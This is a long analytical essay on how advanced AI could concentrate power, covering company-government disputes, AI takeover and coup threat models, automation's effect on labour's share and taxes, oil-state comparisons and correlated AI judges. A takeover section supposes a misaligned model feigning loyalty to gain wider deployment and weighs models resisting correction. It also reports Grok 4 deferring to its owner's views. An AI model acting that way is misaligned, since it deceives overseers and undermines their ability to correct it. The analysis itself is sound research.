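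An AI system can also show something like loyalty without anyone having planned it. In July 2025, users noticed that Grok 4, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering contested questions. xAI said the model had reasoned that, as the company's product, it should find out what xAI or Musk thought. The company changed the model's instructions. Users caught the behavior quickly because Grok displayed its searches.

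### Exclusive access to the strongest systems

Finding flaws in an enemy's computers, designing weapons and planning a political campaign all currently require specialists. These specialists work for many employers in many countries, so opposing sides can usually each hire some. A small group with sole use of much stronger AI could do without most of them, and its opponents would have nothing comparable.

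The group would need a long lead over its rivals and a way to keep it, and neither is easy to get at present. *Could a company overpower nations?* (Cotra, 2026) describes ChatGPT and Claude as fairly interchangeable and puts Anthropic, OpenAI and Google within a few months of one another. A company that keeps its best model to itself also gives up the revenue from selling it, although it can still use the model internally.

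Cotra worries about what happens if AI greatly speeds up AI research. A three-month lead is now worth three months of progress. If progress became ten times faster for everyone, the same lead would equal two and a half years of progress at today's pace. Cotra also expects armies to become wholly dependent on AI for protection against other countries' AI, which would make even a short interruption of supply dangerous. According to The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals* (2026), Altman has described an endgame in which one company shuts out all its rivals and can "melt everyone else's GPUs", the chips that run AI.

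Davidson and colleagues recommend sharing powerful capabilities with several parties that can check one another, such as different branches of government. But each additional party might leak or misuse those capabilities.

### How likely is extreme concentration?

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), a pseudonymous article in the newsletter of the research organisation Forethought, estimates a chance of about 23 per cent that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future. The estimate assumes that superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, arrives this century and that developers solve alignment, so that AI systems reliably do what their controllers intend. If there is a 50 per cent chance that both conditions hold, the overall chance is about 11.5 per cent, plus the chance that at least one condition fails and so few people gain control anyway.

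Most of the 23 per cent comes from routes involving heads of government. The two most likely routes are an autocracy pulling ahead of the democracies in AI and an elected leader joining forces with a leading AI company. Routes through a company leader alone add up to about 8 per cent. nonplus attributes the gap mainly to a company's own government, which can notice the company's growing power and intervene. A president already commands the police and the army, and the government can locate a company's data centres and imprison its executives.

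This seems right, but it assumes that the government sees the danger in time. A very fast advance inside one company would leave it less time to react, and if the government's own AI systems had secret loyalties, there might never be a visible confrontation. The 8 per cent figure should therefore depend on how well governments can inspect what companies build. Companies also still have a long way to go. *Extreme power concentration*, by 80,000 Hours, points out that no company today earns as much as 1 per cent of world GDP.

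The figures rest almost entirely on judgement. nonplus gives wide ranges and explains that they mix gut estimates with a simple model, whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates. Breaking a question into steps can expose a mistake, but it doesn't supply evidence about the steps. Errors in the steps also multiply. If a route needs four things to happen and each has a probability of 0.5, the route has a probability of about 6 per cent. The result is below 3 per cent at 0.4 each and 13 per cent at 0.6, yet few people could explain why they chose 0.5 over 0.6. The ordering of the routes is more useful than the total because it follows from an argument about who can stop whom.

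### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The US defence department gave Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025. The two then fell out because Anthropic would not drop terms that barred the use of its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare or domestic surveillance. In February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Claude, giving the department six months to phase it out, and the department moved to label Anthropic a supply chain risk. The same day, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply the department's classified network.

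Anthropic sued in two courts and received opposite rulings. In California, Judge Rita Lin found that Claude posed no meaningful threat to national security and called the supply chain risk designation "unlawful retaliation", as Kelley (2026) reported in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. Her August order left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude. It blocked the wider measures, which had required other agencies to cut ties with Anthropic and military contractors to give up even unrelated business with the company, according to Popular AI (2026) in *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*.

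On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon in a parallel case under a 2018 law. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the majority found "ample support" for treating Claude as a risk. Anthropic's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked, and the two sides had disagreed over whether the contract allowed its use in a military operation abroad. Anthropic said it was considering further review.

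Each side depended on the other a little. The department needed time to remove Claude, but it had other suppliers. Anthropic could do without the contract because most of its customers were elsewhere. Both had decent outside options, and neither gave way on the terms of use. The government then tried to worsen Anthropic's outside option by targeting its other customers. This was Emerson's fourth move, closing off the other side's alternatives, which a state can attempt on a larger scale than any ordinary customer.

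Stead and Hobbs call the dispute a warning shot for the concentration of power, but readers could conclude that either the government or the company was concentrating it. A government that punishes a supplier for refusing to assist with domestic surveillance weakens a possible check on itself. A company that decides which operations an elected government may carry out also exercises power, and voters cannot remove its executives. The majority in Washington took roughly the second view, writing that "it is the President and the Secretary of War who must determine" how to balance the risks.

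### Flaws in the internet's encryption

Within months the same department was relying on information from Anthropic. The National Security Agency (NSA), part of the defence department, announced on 2 December that leading AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some encryption now in use, according to PBS News' *Tech companies back U.S. call to upgrade encryption systems* (2026). Researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models.

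The New York Times then reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and confine further work to a small team coordinating with the agency, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (December 2026). The agency has since pushed back on such reports (Barrett, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, 2026), so it is unclear what anyone requested or whether the companies refused.

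Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) did not announce a pause in their joint statement of 5 December. They said that they had reported the weaknesses promptly and consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when. They also moved up the replacement of their own encryption, which had been several years away, to the first half of 2027. Ma (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* that the companies have also restricted access to the research. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) describe in *The world is not ending* how the administration and the companies coordinated their messages after a week of conflicting warnings unsettled markets.

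The government relied on the companies for information about the weaknesses, while the companies needed its help to persuade thousands of other organisations to replace their encryption. The companies also had strong reasons to avoid a second fight with the defence department. They conceded on publication and access, and apparently kept the freedom to continue the research. A halt at two American companies would have had limited value anyway because, as they said in their statement, "American labs are not the only research labs".

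This is also the closest case so far to the exclusive access that Davidson and colleagues describe. For some time, a few people at two companies, and later some officials, knew of weaknesses in systems that protect the internet. Anthropic and OpenAI reported the weaknesses and say they pose no immediate threat to the public. Restricting the research is sensible because criminals would want it, but it also keeps the knowledge within a small group that outsiders have to trust to behave well.

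### Pledges, campaign money and shares

Governments can also give way before any dispute starts. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of the largest AI companies signed a "morally binding" commitment at the White House. Days earlier, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed websites of the Commerce Department and the markets regulator. In *The AI "owners" are in and out of control*, Görgen (2026) objects that the commitment leaves audits to the companies' own boards and gives no public authority the power to receive reports or impose sanctions. The government could have demanded more and chose not to. It is hard to tell from outside whether it did so because it depended on the companies or because it agreed with them.

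AI companies and investors also put large sums into the November 2026 midterm elections. Leading the Future, a political committee backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, raised about $125 million in 2025 to support candidates who favour light regulation. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger safeguards. The New York Times reported the same month that Meta was preparing to spend $65 million on state races.

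Leading the Future's first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator running for Congress who had sponsored a state law on AI safety. Bores stayed in the race and used the attack to raise money. The governor signed the law in December 2025, but only after changes that included much lower maximum fines. Industry lobbying may have contributed to those changes.

Candidates in a low-profile primary need money badly, so a large donor has leverage over them. The leverage is weaker when another donor funds the opposite position, as Anthropic did here. Money may buy attention more reliably than votes. In a 2016 field experiment, Joshua Kalla and David Broockman had a campaigning group request meetings with 191 congressional offices. Senior officials were three to four times as likely to attend if the office knew the visitors were donors.

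Congress has not always done what the AI industry wanted. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, Trump pursued a similar aim with an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court. A company that wants a policy may find it easier to win over one head of government than a hundred senators. This is consistent with nonplus's estimate that a partnership between an AI company and a head of government is one of the most likely routes to extreme power.

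Ownership determines who inside a company could enter such a partnership. Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* reports that Anthropic's filing to go public in October 2026 gives public shareholders almost no control. A trust elects a majority of the board, and its trustees may not directly hold company stock. On almost all other matters, a single share owned by the seven co-founders' holding company carries 50.1 per cent of the vote. The founders can therefore give away 80 per cent of their equity, as each has pledged to do, and still outvote everyone else. Their control ends if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days.

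Anthropic needs investors' money, but investors who buy on these terms give up any say in how it uses its models. That protects the company from shareholders who might want it to relax its safety rules for profit. It also means the public depends on the trustees and founders to restrain one another. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* warns that nobody designed or tested corporate governance to handle political power, and that a chief executive could outwit a board or collude with it. OpenAI's board had the legal right to remove Altman in 2023 but could not keep him out.

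### Misaligned systems and self-interested controllers

Davidson and colleagues describe an AI takeover and an AI-enabled coup in three steps each, and only the second step really differs. In both, people first develop superhuman AI. In a takeover, the AI is misaligned and seeks power, while in a coup, a small group controls it. The AI then seizes power for itself or for the group. The two risks also overlap when influence grows more gradually. For example, a vendor and an influence-seeking model would both gain leverage if a benefits agency using the model lost its trained staff, stopped reading files and had no other supplier.

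People who control AI systems and misaligned AI systems begin with different advantages. A controller can own property, sign contracts and hold office, and may already have the legal right to give the necessary orders. A misaligned system has to obtain these powers through people or without their knowledge. But a controller leaves evidence, such as emails and witnesses, and can be threatened with prison, which has no clear equivalent for a model.

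| Safeguard | Against a misaligned system | Against a self-interested controller |
|---|---|---|
| Training a model to do what its developer intends | Helps, if it works | No help, and makes the model a better tool |
| Training a model to refuse unlawful seizures of power | Helps only if the training has worked | Helps, unless the controller can retrain the model |
| Limits on what a model can access | Helps | Little help if the controller sets the limits |
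| Independent audits for hidden aims | Helps | Helps, if the controller cannot choose or mislead the auditor |
| Security against theft and tampering | Helps stop a model copying itself elsewhere | Stops outsiders, but not those already in charge |
| Criminal law and personal liability | Works only through the people responsible | Helps while courts can enforce it |
| One closely guarded national AI project | May help by slowing a race | Makes exclusive access more likely |

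Some of these safeguards conflict. A model that accepted every correction would be safer in one respect, because developers could correct or retrain it if it went wrong, but it would also accept a correction that made it loyal to the chief executive. A model that resisted correction would be harder to misuse, but also harder to fix if its judgement were faulty. Requiring several people from different organisations to approve any change to a model's aims could ease the conflict, because the model could then accept correction without obeying any single person.

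Leaders can also be wrong to believe that they control their AI systems. The argument that a leader could use AI to stage a coup depends on the AI workforce being loyal, and a leader has no better way of checking this than anyone else. A misaligned model seeking wider deployment would have good reason to appear loyal to a leader who was removing limits on its use. Replacing officials with AI would also leave fewer people able to refuse an order or notice that the systems were pursuing their own goals.

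## How far states and firms still depend on people

A leader with a loyal AI workforce no longer needs the officials it replaced. If AI took over work throughout an economy, governments and companies would need far fewer people, and people could lose leverage over both without anyone planning it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could permanently lose the ability to shape the institutions they live under as a result.

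### An argument from dependence

Their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, states and cultures mostly give people what they want at present, but nothing inherent in them guarantees it.
2. People steer these systems deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and also without trying, because the systems can't run without human work and thought.
3. As AI takes over the work and thought, people lose some of both kinds of influence.
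4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
5. Losing influence over one system makes it harder to keep influence over the others.
6. If the losses go far enough, people can no longer command resources or affect outcomes, and may struggle to meet even basic needs.

The step about human work applies Emerson's rule to a whole society, so that people have power over a government or a company to the extent that it depends on them. Most people have money to spend because somebody needs their work. Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of US GDP, and according to Kulveit and colleagues, workers' share of GDP has stayed near 60 per cent for over a century.

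Competition could make states and firms less dependent on people even if nobody seeks influence. A company that keeps people in charge of decisions its rivals have automated may lose business to them, and a state that does the same may fall behind other states. But a controller or an influence-seeking system could gain leverage more easily in a society that no longer needed most of its members.

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine reach a similar conclusion by asking what powerful organisations get from investing in people. Governments build schools and courts partly because productive citizens pay more tax. Technology companies have offered free meals and done their employees' laundry because skilled staff could leave. If AI can do the work, neither investment pays. Drago and Laine call this the intelligence curse, after the resource curse that some political scientists see in oil-rich states.

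People gain leverage from being needed only if they can refuse to work, so laws on strikes, unions and changing jobs matter as well as the demand for labour. Slave-owners depended on the people they enslaved, who could rarely withhold their work. After the Black Death made labour scarce in the fourteenth century, wages rose in much of western Europe, while landlords in much of eastern Europe eventually tightened serfdom.

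Rulers may also look after people for reasons other than their work. Kulveit and colleagues treat public schooling as a response to the state's need for its citizens. The political scientist Agustina Paglayan, whom they cite, traces many early school systems to rulers who wanted a more obedient population after violent unrest. If she is right, the threat of revolt was a stronger reason for schooling than the need for skills, and automation would have to remove that threat, as well as the need for people's work, before rulers could ignore them.

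### Labour's share of income

Labour's share of income, the fraction of an economy's output that goes to people as pay, is a rough measure of how much the economy depends on work. What AI does to it turns on how easily capital, such as machines and software, can take the place of workers. Economists often describe production with this formula:

Y = (aK^ρ + (1 − a)L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Y is output, K is capital, L is labour and a is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the weight of capital. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how strongly firms switch to capital when workers become relatively more expensive. If σ is 2, a 1 per cent rise in wages relative to the cost of capital leads firms to use 2 per cent more capital per worker. The formula assumes that σ stays constant. If each worker earns what one more worker would add to output, labour's share is

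s = (1 − a)/(a(K/L)^ρ + 1 − a)

Suppose a is 0.4 and capital per worker starts at 1, so labour's share is 60 per cent. Capital per worker then grows tenfold while the workforce stays the same.

| σ | Labour's share afterwards | Growth in output | Growth in wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 94% | 1.6 times | 2.4 times |
| 1 | 60% | 2.5 times | 2.5 times |
| 2 | 32% | 3.5 times | 1.9 times |

When σ, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, is below 1, firms need workers and capital together, as a haulage firm needs both drivers and lorries. Extra lorries make drivers more valuable, so labour's share of income rises. When σ is above 1, firms can use the new capital instead of workers, and labour's share falls. When σ is exactly 1, the share stays the same. Early growth models assumed this value, according to *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025).

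Wages nearly double in the bottom row even though labour's share nearly halves. Workers in such an economy would be much richer, but the economy would depend on them much less, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. They use "absolute disempowerment" for a world where people struggle to afford necessities, for instance because automated firms outbid them for land and energy. The two could happen at quite different times. In the model in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), more AI lowers labour's share if σ exceeds 1, but it cuts wages only if σ exceeds about 3.

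Past estimates of σ, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, are reassuring but are weak evidence about AI. The best summary of them, *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution* (Gechert, Havranek and colleagues, 2022), collected 3,186 estimates from 121 studies. The average was 0.9, which fell to 0.3 after correction for publication bias and two problems of method. If σ were that low for AI, a large increase in AI capital would raise labour's share of income. But *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026) points out that the existing estimates concern traditional capital. A machine such as a lathe needs a human operator, while an AI agent may do the operator's job itself.

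A single σ also doesn't show which tasks remain. If some essential tasks are hard to automate, they can hold back the whole economy, and the people who do them are in a strong position. Their number greatly affects how widely leverage is spread. Millions of people can still withhold work that others need if the remaining tasks are nursing, teaching and plumbing, but perhaps only a few thousand can if the remaining task is supervising a few data centres, even though labour's share of income could be the same in both cases.

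High wages wouldn't show that this position was safe. In a simulation that Kulveit and colleagues adapt from work by economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, wages rise for some time as automation advances, then collapse before machines have taken over every task. People may also give up their position early. Students have little reason to train for a job they expect AI to do, and employers have little reason to pay for the training. The benefits agency lost its outside option in much the same way, as its trained staff left.

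In earlier waves of automation, people moved from manual work to work that needed more thought. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) doubts that they could make a similar move again, because AI also competes with them for work that needs thought. Carvalho presents the worst outcomes as a tail risk, meaning they are unlikely but would be bad enough to deserve attention.

Firms also need people as customers. A café chain would lose sales if automation eliminated its customers' wages. But companies can also sell to other companies, governments and the owners of capital, who may want rockets or data centres more than coffee. An economy could keep growing on such orders while the part of it that serves ordinary households shrank.

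### Taxes on work

Governments depend on work most visibly through taxes. Taxes on labour bring in about half of tax revenue in the European Union. In the United States, individual income taxes and payroll taxes supplied more than four-fifths of federal revenue in the 2024 fiscal year, although part of the income tax falls on investment income. Taxes on company profits made up only 11.5 per cent of revenue in the average OECD country in 2022.

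In November 2026, Bastani, Graetz and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure*, estimated what automation would do to public finances in the EU. Their starting point is an accounting identity, into which they put tax rates for 2023:

b = g − 0.370s − 0.196(1 − s) − 0.196(1 − g) − r

Here b is the government's deficit before interest payments, as a fraction of value added (roughly GDP). Public services such as health care and education cost g, which is 0.183, and labour's share s is 0.519. The three middle terms are taxes on labour, capital and private consumption. The last term, r, is all other taxes minus cash benefits and other spending. Labour taxes therefore raise about 19 per cent of value added and capital taxes about 9 per cent.

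In the model behind the identity, private firms and public services each carry out a range of tasks, some of which capital can do. Workers initially do 46 per cent of the tasks in the private sector and 78 per cent in public services. Automation lets capital do more of them, at an initial saving of 20 per cent per task. In the main scenario, capital takes over another 5 per cent of private tasks and 2.5 per cent of public ones. Everyone stays in work, and firms can rent as much capital as they like at a fixed price.

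Output then grows by 12 per cent, wages by only 2.8 per cent and capital income by 23 per cent, so labour's share falls by about 4.5 percentage points. Because the tax rate on capital is 17.4 points lower than the rate on labour, the government loses tax revenue worth about 0.8 per cent of value added (4.5 × 0.174). Whether the deficit rises depends mainly on public services.

| Assumption | Change in deficit if public services grow with demand | Change if services stay fixed |
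|---|---|---|
| Main scenario | +0.87 points | −1.54 points |
| Foreigners own all the new capital and pay tax on it at home | +2.9 points | +2.9 points |
| Foreigners own it but pay tax where firms use it | +0.8 points | +0.2 points |
| The amount of capital cannot grow | +0.47 points | −0.34 points |

The results vary by country, depending on the gap between the two tax rates. In the main scenario, where services grow to meet demand, the deficit rises by 0.41 points in Luxembourg and 1.43 points in Slovakia. Bastani and colleagues present these as scenarios, not forecasts, and they probably understate the increase because they assume full employment.

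Unlike an oil state, a government in this position is short of money and still needs its workers. At 2023 tax rates, capital taxes would raise more than labour taxes only if labour's share of income fell below about 35 per cent, and the main scenario leaves it near 47. In the earlier example with σ equal to 2, a tenfold rise in capital took the share to 32 per cent, just below that threshold. The fiscal part of the argument therefore holds only with far more automation than this model considers, or much higher taxes on capital.

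A shortage of money can still shift leverage. If foreign companies own the new capital, a government that wants to tax it has to deal with owners who could move their business elsewhere more easily than most workers could leave. The cheapest way to close the deficit may also be at the expense of people who don't work. Bastani and colleagues calculate that letting cash benefits rise only with consumer prices would save about 2 per cent of value added, which is more than the increase in the deficit. Pensioners could buy as much as before, but would fall steadily behind everyone who owned capital.

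### Soldiers, police and consent

A government also needs people to enforce its decisions, and Kulveit and colleagues describe two ways this restrains it. It can't do too much harm to the communities that supply its soldiers and police, because those forces might overthrow it or stand aside while others did. Individual soldiers can also refuse an order, as Kwak did in Seoul. Automated weapons and surveillance would weaken both restraints.

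The rest of the population can refuse to cooperate as well. Tax offices rely on most people paying without being forced, and a strike or mass protest works by withholding something the government needs. Automation makes strikes less disruptive to the government, and AI surveillance could help the police break up a protest before it grows. A government that no longer feared either would have less reason to offer concessions.

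Armies and police forces still employ millions of people, so the restraint these people place on rulers is probably the furthest from disappearing. It could also disappear unevenly, because a ruler can become less dependent on an army by automating only part of it. A small automated force that can guard the capital may be enough to survive a mutiny elsewhere.

### How losses could spread

People who lose influence in the economy might use the state to get it back, for example by voting for higher taxes on AI companies. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that this would work reliably, because influence over the economy, the state or culture can be used to gain influence over the others, whether or not that helps people. Tobacco companies spent decades using their money to shape both laws and attitudes to smoking. An AI company could do the same with more money and better tools.

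Culture has always depended on people to spread ideas, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to die out with them. AI systems can now also produce and spread ideas. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot developed a volatile persona and called itself Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts entered the training data of later models, and some unrelated models now adopt the same persona after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little damage, but it spread partly because models reproduce it easily.

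Remedies can also give the state more power. If the state supports people who have lost their jobs, it gains economic leverage over them because they depend on it. If it polices harmful AI content, it gains more power over what people read.

The links are plausible, but whether the losses grow without limit depends on how strong the links are. Suppose each loss of influence causes a further loss f times as large. If f is below 1, the total is 1/(1 − f) times the first loss, so an f of 0.5 doubles it. If f is 1 or more, the total has no limit. Kulveit and colleagues give historical examples of such links but don't estimate their strength, so it remains a conjecture that losses that reinforce one another would lead people to lose control permanently. They suggest tracking indicators such as AI's share of GDP, unsupervised AI spending and the complexity of new laws, which would help settle the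 question.

### What oil states show

Some countries already live mainly on income that requires little work from their citizens. In these rentier states, most of which sell oil, the government can keep taxes low, buy support and pay for a large security force. In *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, Ross (2013) finds robust evidence that petroleum makes authoritarian regimes last longer.

His earlier statistical work, which covered 1971 to 1997, tested three explanations and found at least limited support for each. Citizens who pay little tax and receive generous benefits may demand less of their government. Oil money can pay for repression. Growth based on oil may also fail to produce the educated, specialised workforce that has bargaining power against a ruling elite. All three could apply to a state that relied on taxes from AI companies.

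Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, disputed the finding. Oil-rich dictatorships might have stayed dictatorships for other reasons, such as their history, so Haber and Menaldo compared each country with itself as its resource income changed between 1800 and 2006. They found no systematic resource curse. Of 53 states that relied on resources, they classed only eight as possibly cursed.

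Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and concluded that both sides were partly right. Before the 1970s, a few international companies kept most of the profits from oil in poorer countries. Governments then nationalised the industry or forced better terms. From 1940 to 1980, oil producers and other countries became democracies at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without much oil became democracies more than twice as often as oil producers, and five times as often when Andersen and Ross counted only the larger producers as oil states. They also argued that Haber and Menaldo should have compared oil states with states that had no oil, rather than looking at whether oil states became more democratic over time.

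This reply is convincing on the timing. It matters for AI because the harm seems to come from governments collecting the money. Today AI companies and their investors collect most of the income from AI. A state that taxed that income heavily to share it out would move closer to the position of the oil states after 1980.

Most of the evidence concerns whether dictatorships become democratic, so we can infer much less from it about established democracies. A 2019 study by Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. The effect also varies by region and level of development. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* cites work by the political scientist Thad Dunning showing that oil-rich countries in Latin America have been more democratic than their neighbours. *Oil and Democracy in Russia* (Treisman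 2010) found that where an oil industry already exists, even large increases in income have only a minor effect on the regime.

Similarly wealthy dictatorships can also treat their people very differently. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compared Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which each had slightly more than $8,000 of resource income per person from 1995 to 2014. By 2010 Oman had cut child deaths to 9 per thousand births, while Equatorial Guinea still had 109. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers provide welfare when they face a credible threat of revolt. If so, income that doesn't depend on citizens is most dangerous when security forces don't depend on them either. AI might provide both the income and the security forces, while oil provides only the income.

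Norway is the usual counterexample. It invests its oil revenue in a public fund that was worth more than $1.7 trillion in 2025, or over $300,000 per person, and it remains one of the world's most democratic countries. But it had been a stable democracy with a capable civil service for decades before it found oil. Oil supplies roughly 30 per cent of state revenue, and most Norwegians work and pay substantial taxes, so the state has never stopped depending on its people. Norway's experience shows that good institutions can survive a windfall, but not what happens when work loses its value.

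Alaska voters created the Alaska Permanent Fund in 1976 to hold part of the state's oil wealth, and since 1982 it has paid nearly every resident a yearly dividend. The state constitution protects the fund's capital but not the dividend. In 2016, after oil revenue had collapsed, the governor vetoed about half the money set aside for dividends, and each recipient got $1,022. The state's supreme court upheld the veto the next year. Alaskans could still vote, and the dividend was popular, but they had no legally enforceable right to it.

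### Votes and rights without economic value

*How to Count AIs* (2026) gives the simplest reply to this argument, which is that people will "retain the power to vote, elect representatives, and regulate AI." Pensioners are good evidence for it. Most of them do no paid work, yet politicians who threaten pensions tend to lose support. In 2023, EU governments spent 17.6 per cent of value added on pensions and other cash benefits, almost as much as on public services.

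Pensioners, though, have allies among workers, who expect to grow old themselves and many of whom have parents who would need their help if pensions fell. A majority without work would have to rely on its own votes and on a government that still did what voters asked. Voters have formal authority over a government, just as an official has over a draft. If ministers depended on AI systems to propose laws, write them and explain their effects, an election could change the ministers without changing much of what the state did.

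People may also fail to vote for the policies that would preserve their influence. *What is Work For?* (2026) cites research linking exposure to automation with support for right-wing populist parties that often oppose expanding welfare payments. Those voters may care more about work and status than about benefits, and they may be right that a monthly payment is a poor substitute for being needed.

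Rights can last long after the reasons for granting them are gone. Disabled claimants at the hypothetical benefits agency are entitled to support even if the state never expects to profit from their work, and judges enforce such rights without asking what the claimant contributes. But somebody still has to decide the claims properly. The agency's claimants kept all their legal rights while its draft decisions began to go against them.

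Some groups have lost their position once nobody needed their services. Carvalho mentions Japan's samurai, whose skill with swords was no match for conscripted peasants with rifles. After the Meiji restoration of 1868, the government introduced conscription, converted the samurai's hereditary stipends into bonds and banned most of them from wearing swords in public. A samurai rebellion in 1877 failed. But the samurai were a small privileged minority, and many other Japanese had no reason to defend them. A democracy that tried to take away most voters' position would face far more resistance, at least while those voters could still obstruct it.

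### Sharing ownership and taxing computing

If work stops bringing in income, people could live on income from a share of the capital instead. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) argues that a falling labour share is politically dangerous mainly when workers own little of the capital stock, and cites Norway as a country that avoided the danger. Norway's sovereign wealth fund owns around 1.5 per cent of the world's listed shares, so a country can receive some of the profits of AI companies without having any of its own.

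Governments could also raise the money by taxing computing. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, propose a token tax. Tokens are the small pieces of text that language models read and write, and AI companies usually charge by the token. A 10 per cent tax would add 10 cents to each dollar of use. Governments would collect it where customers use the model, so countries without AI companies would receive revenue too. The cloud provider that runs the model would check the number of tokens. If that failed, it would apply a standard rate, and as a last resort it would allow a full audit of the system.

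Companies that run models on their own computers would be harder to check, which Irwin and colleagues list among the unsolved problems. They also worry that the countries with the leading AI companies could block token taxes. Their proposal would exempt business use to avoid distorting production, so a company that replaced its clerks with a model would seem to pay no token tax on the model's work. The tax could therefore raise revenue without making it less attractive to replace people.

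Neither a fund nor a tax restores the leverage that comes from being needed. Workers can strike, but people who receive a dividend have nothing to withhold. Their position depends on the form of the payment. A benefit that parliament renews each year gives the state leverage over the recipients. Shares in a person's own name are harder to take away, and shares with votes also give the holder some say over what the company does, though ordinary shares in Anthropic would give almost none.

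Kulveit and colleagues cite an argument by the AI researcher Beren Millidge that even secure ownership of capital may not preserve power during rapid technological change. England's landed aristocracy entered the industrial revolution with most of the country's wealth and lost power to entrepreneurs who used new capital better. The aristocrats stayed comfortable for generations, though, and most people might accept a similar outcome.

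Timing probably matters more than the choice between a fund and a tax. Carvalho argues that elites would have no incentive to support a basic income once they no longer needed workers, and Irwin and colleagues want governments to pass a token tax before they lose the incentive to do so. In the simulations in *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), deeper automation concentrates wealth further and faster, which shortens the period in which intervention is easy. Workers are in the best position to demand a legal claim on income from AI while employers and tax offices still need them.

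## Divided authority, competing suppliers and the ability to leave or punish

Leverage over one official is worth more when that official can act alone. A vendor with leverage over a minister can get the rules on disability benefits tightened if the minister can change them without anyone else's approval, but that leverage isn't enough if the change also needs a vote in parliament and has to survive a court challenge.

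### Veto players

The political scientist George Tsebelis built a theory of government on this difference in *Veto Players* (2002). A veto player is a person or body that has to agree before a policy can change. Suppose a benefits budget stands at 50, and each player accepts any change that brings it closer to their preferred figure. A player who wants 60 accepts anything between 50 and 70, and one who wants 80 accepts anything between 50 and 110, so the two can agree on any figure from 50 to 70. A third player who wants 40 accepts only cuts, so the budget stays at 50. But a third player who wants 70 accepts everything the other two could agree on, so adding this player's veto changes nothing, which Tsebelis calls absorption.

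Veto players protect whatever is already in place, so they make it harder to pass both harmful laws and laws that would undo a harmful contract. Tsebelis argues that officials and judges have more freedom when many players would have to agree to overrule them. An agency under a divided parliament, and the software that drafts the agency's decisions, can therefore move far from what parliament intended before parliament acts.

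Federal systems also divide authority by territory. One American state can drop a faulty benefits system while its neighbour keeps it, and voters can compare the results. The comparison is less useful if both states buy from the same company. In 2024 KFF Health News counted 25 states that had contracts with Deloitte for their Medicaid eligibility systems.

### Five offices and one model

Suppose an unlawful order needs approval from five offices, and each has a 1 in 10 chance of wrongly approving it. If the offices judge independently, the chance that all five approve it is 1 in 100,000. If all five follow the same AI model, and it makes the same mistake in every office, the chance is 1 in 10. The law requires five approvals in both cases, but when the offices share a model, four of them add no further check and are, in Tsebelis's terms, absorbed.

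A government would have an ordinary reason to prefer the shared model. If each office also wrongly blocks a lawful order with probability 0.1, five independent offices block 41 per cent of lawful orders (1 − 0.9⁵), while a shared model blocks 10 per cent. Most staff would probably see the change as an end to pointless delays.

Offices could instead use models from different companies, but this gives less independence than one might expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge questions such as whether one sentence follows from another. A hundred people had already labelled each item, and Kohli counted the majority's answer as correct. A standard formula from survey statistics converts the correlation between the models' errors into a number of independent votes:

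n = k/(1 + (k − 1)φ)

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. In the main test φ was 0.391, so nine judges were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent votes. All nine were wrong on 5.1 per cent of the items, whereas independent judges with the same error rates would all have been wrong on fewer than 0.1 per cent. Kohli estimates that panels of people had about twice as many independent votes as the models.

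If the five offices' mistakes had a correlation of 0.39, the chance that they would wrongly approve the unlawful order would depend on how the mistakes cluster. The chance would be about 3.9 per cent if the offices all decided as one 39 per cent of the time and independently otherwise, and 1.4 per cent if the mistakes followed a beta-binomial distribution, which is a smoother pattern of clustering. Both figures are more than a thousand times the chance with independent offices.

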